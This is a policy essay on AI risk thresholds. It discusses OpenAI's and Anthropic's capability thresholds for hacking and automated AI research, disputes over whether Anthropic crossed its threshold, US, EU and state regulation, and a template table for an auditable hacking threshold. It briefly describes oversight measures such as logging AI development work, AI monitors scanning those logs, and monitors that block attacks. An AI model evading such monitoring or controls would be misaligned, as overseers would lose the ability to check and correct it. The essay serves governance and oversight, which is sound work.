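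Astra and Sol scored very close to each other on a general index, OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but differed widely on several other tests. A regulator who used the index alone would probably have put both models on the same side of a threshold.

thezvi gives OpenAI credit for reporting that Astra had crossed the threshold, and OpenAI did expand its monitoring. But a less cautious company could have used the same wording to put Astra one level lower, and nobody outside could have proved it wrong.

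The hacking classification is weak for a different reason. It doesn't show how much the new model improved, because the earlier GPT-6 Astra had already reached Critical, OpenAI's highest level. Outside testers didn't settle this either, since AISI placed the new model at the frontier while the security company Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

Anterola and colleagues would use a series of hacking thresholds, with separate ones for finding software flaws and for breaking into a defended network from start to finish. Systems of AI agents have already found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws in open-source software, which would cross the first threshold but not the second. Separate thresholds are also fairer to unusual designs, since a new architecture may be much better at one task than the other.

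### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic treats its threshold for automated AI research as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also treats the threshold as met if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which requires all of the following:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
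- That progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automation, and not extra staff or computing power, explains much of the doubling.
- Further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

Doubling here means two years of normal progress in one year. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, their product grows by a factor of 9. In a year at double the rate, it would grow by a factor of about 81.

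The policy was less clear in February 2026, when it referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could also mean doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic ruled out that reading in April. The two readings give very different results. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the company's best internal model considered themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR's estimate of the increase in the rate of progress, based on benchmark scores, was only 1.9 times. Staff estimates of their own productivity may be far too high, but even a sixth of that figure would have met the threshold under the productivity reading.

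People still disagreed after the correction. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. After METR's wider study in November, thezvi quoted METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the same policy and concluded that the company had crossed the threshold.

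Part of the difficulty is that the policy has no rule for uncertainty. METR's estimate of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic was just below the threshold if it applies when the central estimate reaches 2, well over it if it applies when the upper end of the interval reaches 2, and some way below it if it applies only when the lower end does. Anyone who chooses the rule after seeing the estimate therefore also chooses whether the threshold was met.

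On 10 November Anthropic told investors, in an amendment to its share prospectus, that it had met the threshold. The determination was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". One day earlier, in documentation for its new Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not believe that model met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's future research.

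Counting expected progress makes sense because benchmark scores reveal an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. Anthropic had admitted in an earlier amendment that it once recognised an acceleration too late. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic didn't state in the filing which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. The company also redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR still published its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Zinner, the evidence it couldn't discuss included forecasts for future models.

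A company could make such a forecast checkable without publishing it at once by giving a dated copy to an auditor, who would release it after a year alongside the actual results. This wouldn't help anyone judge the first forecast in time, but a company with a record of poor forecasts would find it harder to rely on the next one.

Anthropic also did not say in the filing what would happen next, because it was still "evaluating the implications". Its policy contains plans for this threshold, including logs of all critical AI development work, AI systems that search those logs for security threats, and outside review of its risk reports. The commitment to delay development is narrower. It applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, and ends once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Outsiders can check few of the facts this commitment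 depends on.

### What the law defines

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk by its outcome. They cover risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. In California the $1 billion refers to property damage from a single incident. Neither definition depends on a model's architecture, and after a disaster an outsider could usually tell whether the harm exceeded the threshold.

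The American definition is an incomplete risk threshold because it sets a severity of 50 deaths but no maximum probability. Britain's HSE also chose 50 deaths for its limit on major accidents, but paired that figure with a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. Two companies could accept the American definition and still set maximum probabilities that differ by a factor of 1,000.

Anterola and colleagues note that California can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework but not for missing a shared limit. A developer that promises to stop at 20% on a specified test therefore takes a legal risk that a developer promising "appropriate safeguards" avoids. Such a law can make developers follow their commitments but also encourage them to commit to less.

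Companies can also separate their legal promises from their main policies. Anthropic's scaling policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, and separate compliance documents deal with statutory definitions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the company's compliance framework is weaker than its scaling policy and has no binding provisions on internal use. If so, an outsider checking what the state can enforce has to read the compliance framework rather than the better-known scaling policy.

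In the Seoul commitments of 2024, leading AI companies agreed to set their own thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring signatories to define measurable levels of risk, mainly in terms of capability, and to allow a safety margin. Signatories still choose the levels, but the European Commission can ask whether those levels are measurable. Anterola and colleagues see the code as one route to an enforceable common limit.

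The US federal government, by contrast, has favored secrecy. A June 2026 executive order called for a framework under which developers give the government access to their models up to 30 days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the White House intended to keep the framework secret. By August, the government had used export controls to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days, without published criteria.

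De Mooy accepts that the government needs to keep some of its tests secret, but not the conditions that trigger a review. For decades, the United States has published the limits on encryption strength and chip performance in its export rules while keeping its assessment methods classified. The same approach would suit AI. Keeping test questions secret makes a test better because developers can't train on them. Keeping a threshold secret mainly prevents developers from planning for it and the public from noticing when officials ignore it.

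### Who should choose the number

Developers know their systems best and can revise a threshold within weeks. Anthropic argues that nobody can yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model is dangerous, so it recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" for safety instead of relying on fixed measures. In February 2026 it admitted that showing a model had not crossed its previous AI-research threshold had required more subjective judgement than it liked.

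Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy matched capability levels with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. The company had promised to pause if it couldn't meet that standard. Semafor's *anthropic eases ai safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concludes that a policy that is built on strong arguments and that the company can rewrite at any time ultimately depends on trust. Anthropic does publish and explain its changes, so outsiders can at least see when a limit has changed.

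A regulator can bind all competitors at once, which removes the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise. It can also demand internal scores and punish a company that hides them. But it may act slowly, know too little about the technology or, as in the federal case, use its discretion without explaining why.

Standards bodies are better at technical detail and can work across borders. The industrial control standard IEC 61508 leaves others to decide how many accidents are tolerable. This is sensible because the engineers who write a standard have no mandate to decide how much risk other people should bear, and many of them work for the companies it covers.

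The public has the best claim to decide how much risk from AI is tolerable, since most people a large accident would harm have no say in a model's release. A legislature could debate that question, as Britain's Parliament did for Canvey Island, but it would be poorly suited to deciding how many simulated networks a tester should use.

The best arrangement is therefore for a legislature to set how much harm is tolerable, a standards body to turn that limit into a test, and a regulator to enforce it. Developers supply evidence and may set stricter limits for themselves. Anthropic recommends something similar. It thinks third parties should ultimately decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are good enough, with standards bodies and auditors filling in until then.

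### A template for an auditable threshold

An outsider can check a threshold if its wording covers the eight items in this table. The example is for hacking, and its numbers are invented except for the two error rates, which follow from the number of attempts.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm limited | Cyberattacks that each cause over $1 billion in damage. Across the industry, AI may add at most one in 100 years |
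| Metric | Share of simulated company networks, with active defenders, that the system takes over completely. The threshold is 20% |
| Configuration | The exact model version at its highest reasoning and loop settings, with refusals off, standard tools, and $5,000 of computing per attempt at fixed reference prices |
| Margin | The risk model reaches the harm limit at a success rate of 40%, so the threshold is half that |
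| Error rates | One attempt on each of 44 networks, drawn at random from a large secret pool. Five successes count as crossing. This misses a 20% model 4.4% of the time and flags a 5% model 6.7% of the time |
| Required response | The developer tells the regulator within three days. Only vetted customers may use the model until an outside tester confirms that its safeguards stop 95% of test attacks |
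| Designs covered | Any system that can send commands to a computer, whatever its architecture |
| Events that force revision | A billion-dollar attack using a system that passed, a system that takes over 80% of the networks, a new architecture that changes what experts infer from a score, or two years without a review |

An outside tester should draw the networks, run the attempts and publish the number of successes. A developer that disputes the result could ask for another draw under the same rules, up to a fixed number of repeats.

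More attempts would reduce the role of luck, but they wouldn't help if the risk model were wrong or if criminals spent more than $5,000 per attempt. The margin allows for those mistakes. It also makes the worst error very rare, because a model with a true success rate of 40% would fail to trigger the threshold in fewer than one in 100,000 tests.

The imaginary Models A and B show how this wording applies to different architectures. Both succeed on 60% of hacking tasks. If they did as well on these networks, both would almost certainly cross the threshold. A's monitor stops 95% of attacks, so its developer could widen access once an outside tester had confirmed the figure. B's monitor stops only half, so B would stay limited to vetted customers until its developer added better safeguards. The wording doesn't mention chains of thought, so B's developer could use another safeguard that works.

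The weakest entry is the 40%, which would have to come from a risk model. If the estimated harm from public access exceeded the limit at every score, as it did in the cybercrime calculation, the regulator would have to restrict access directly.
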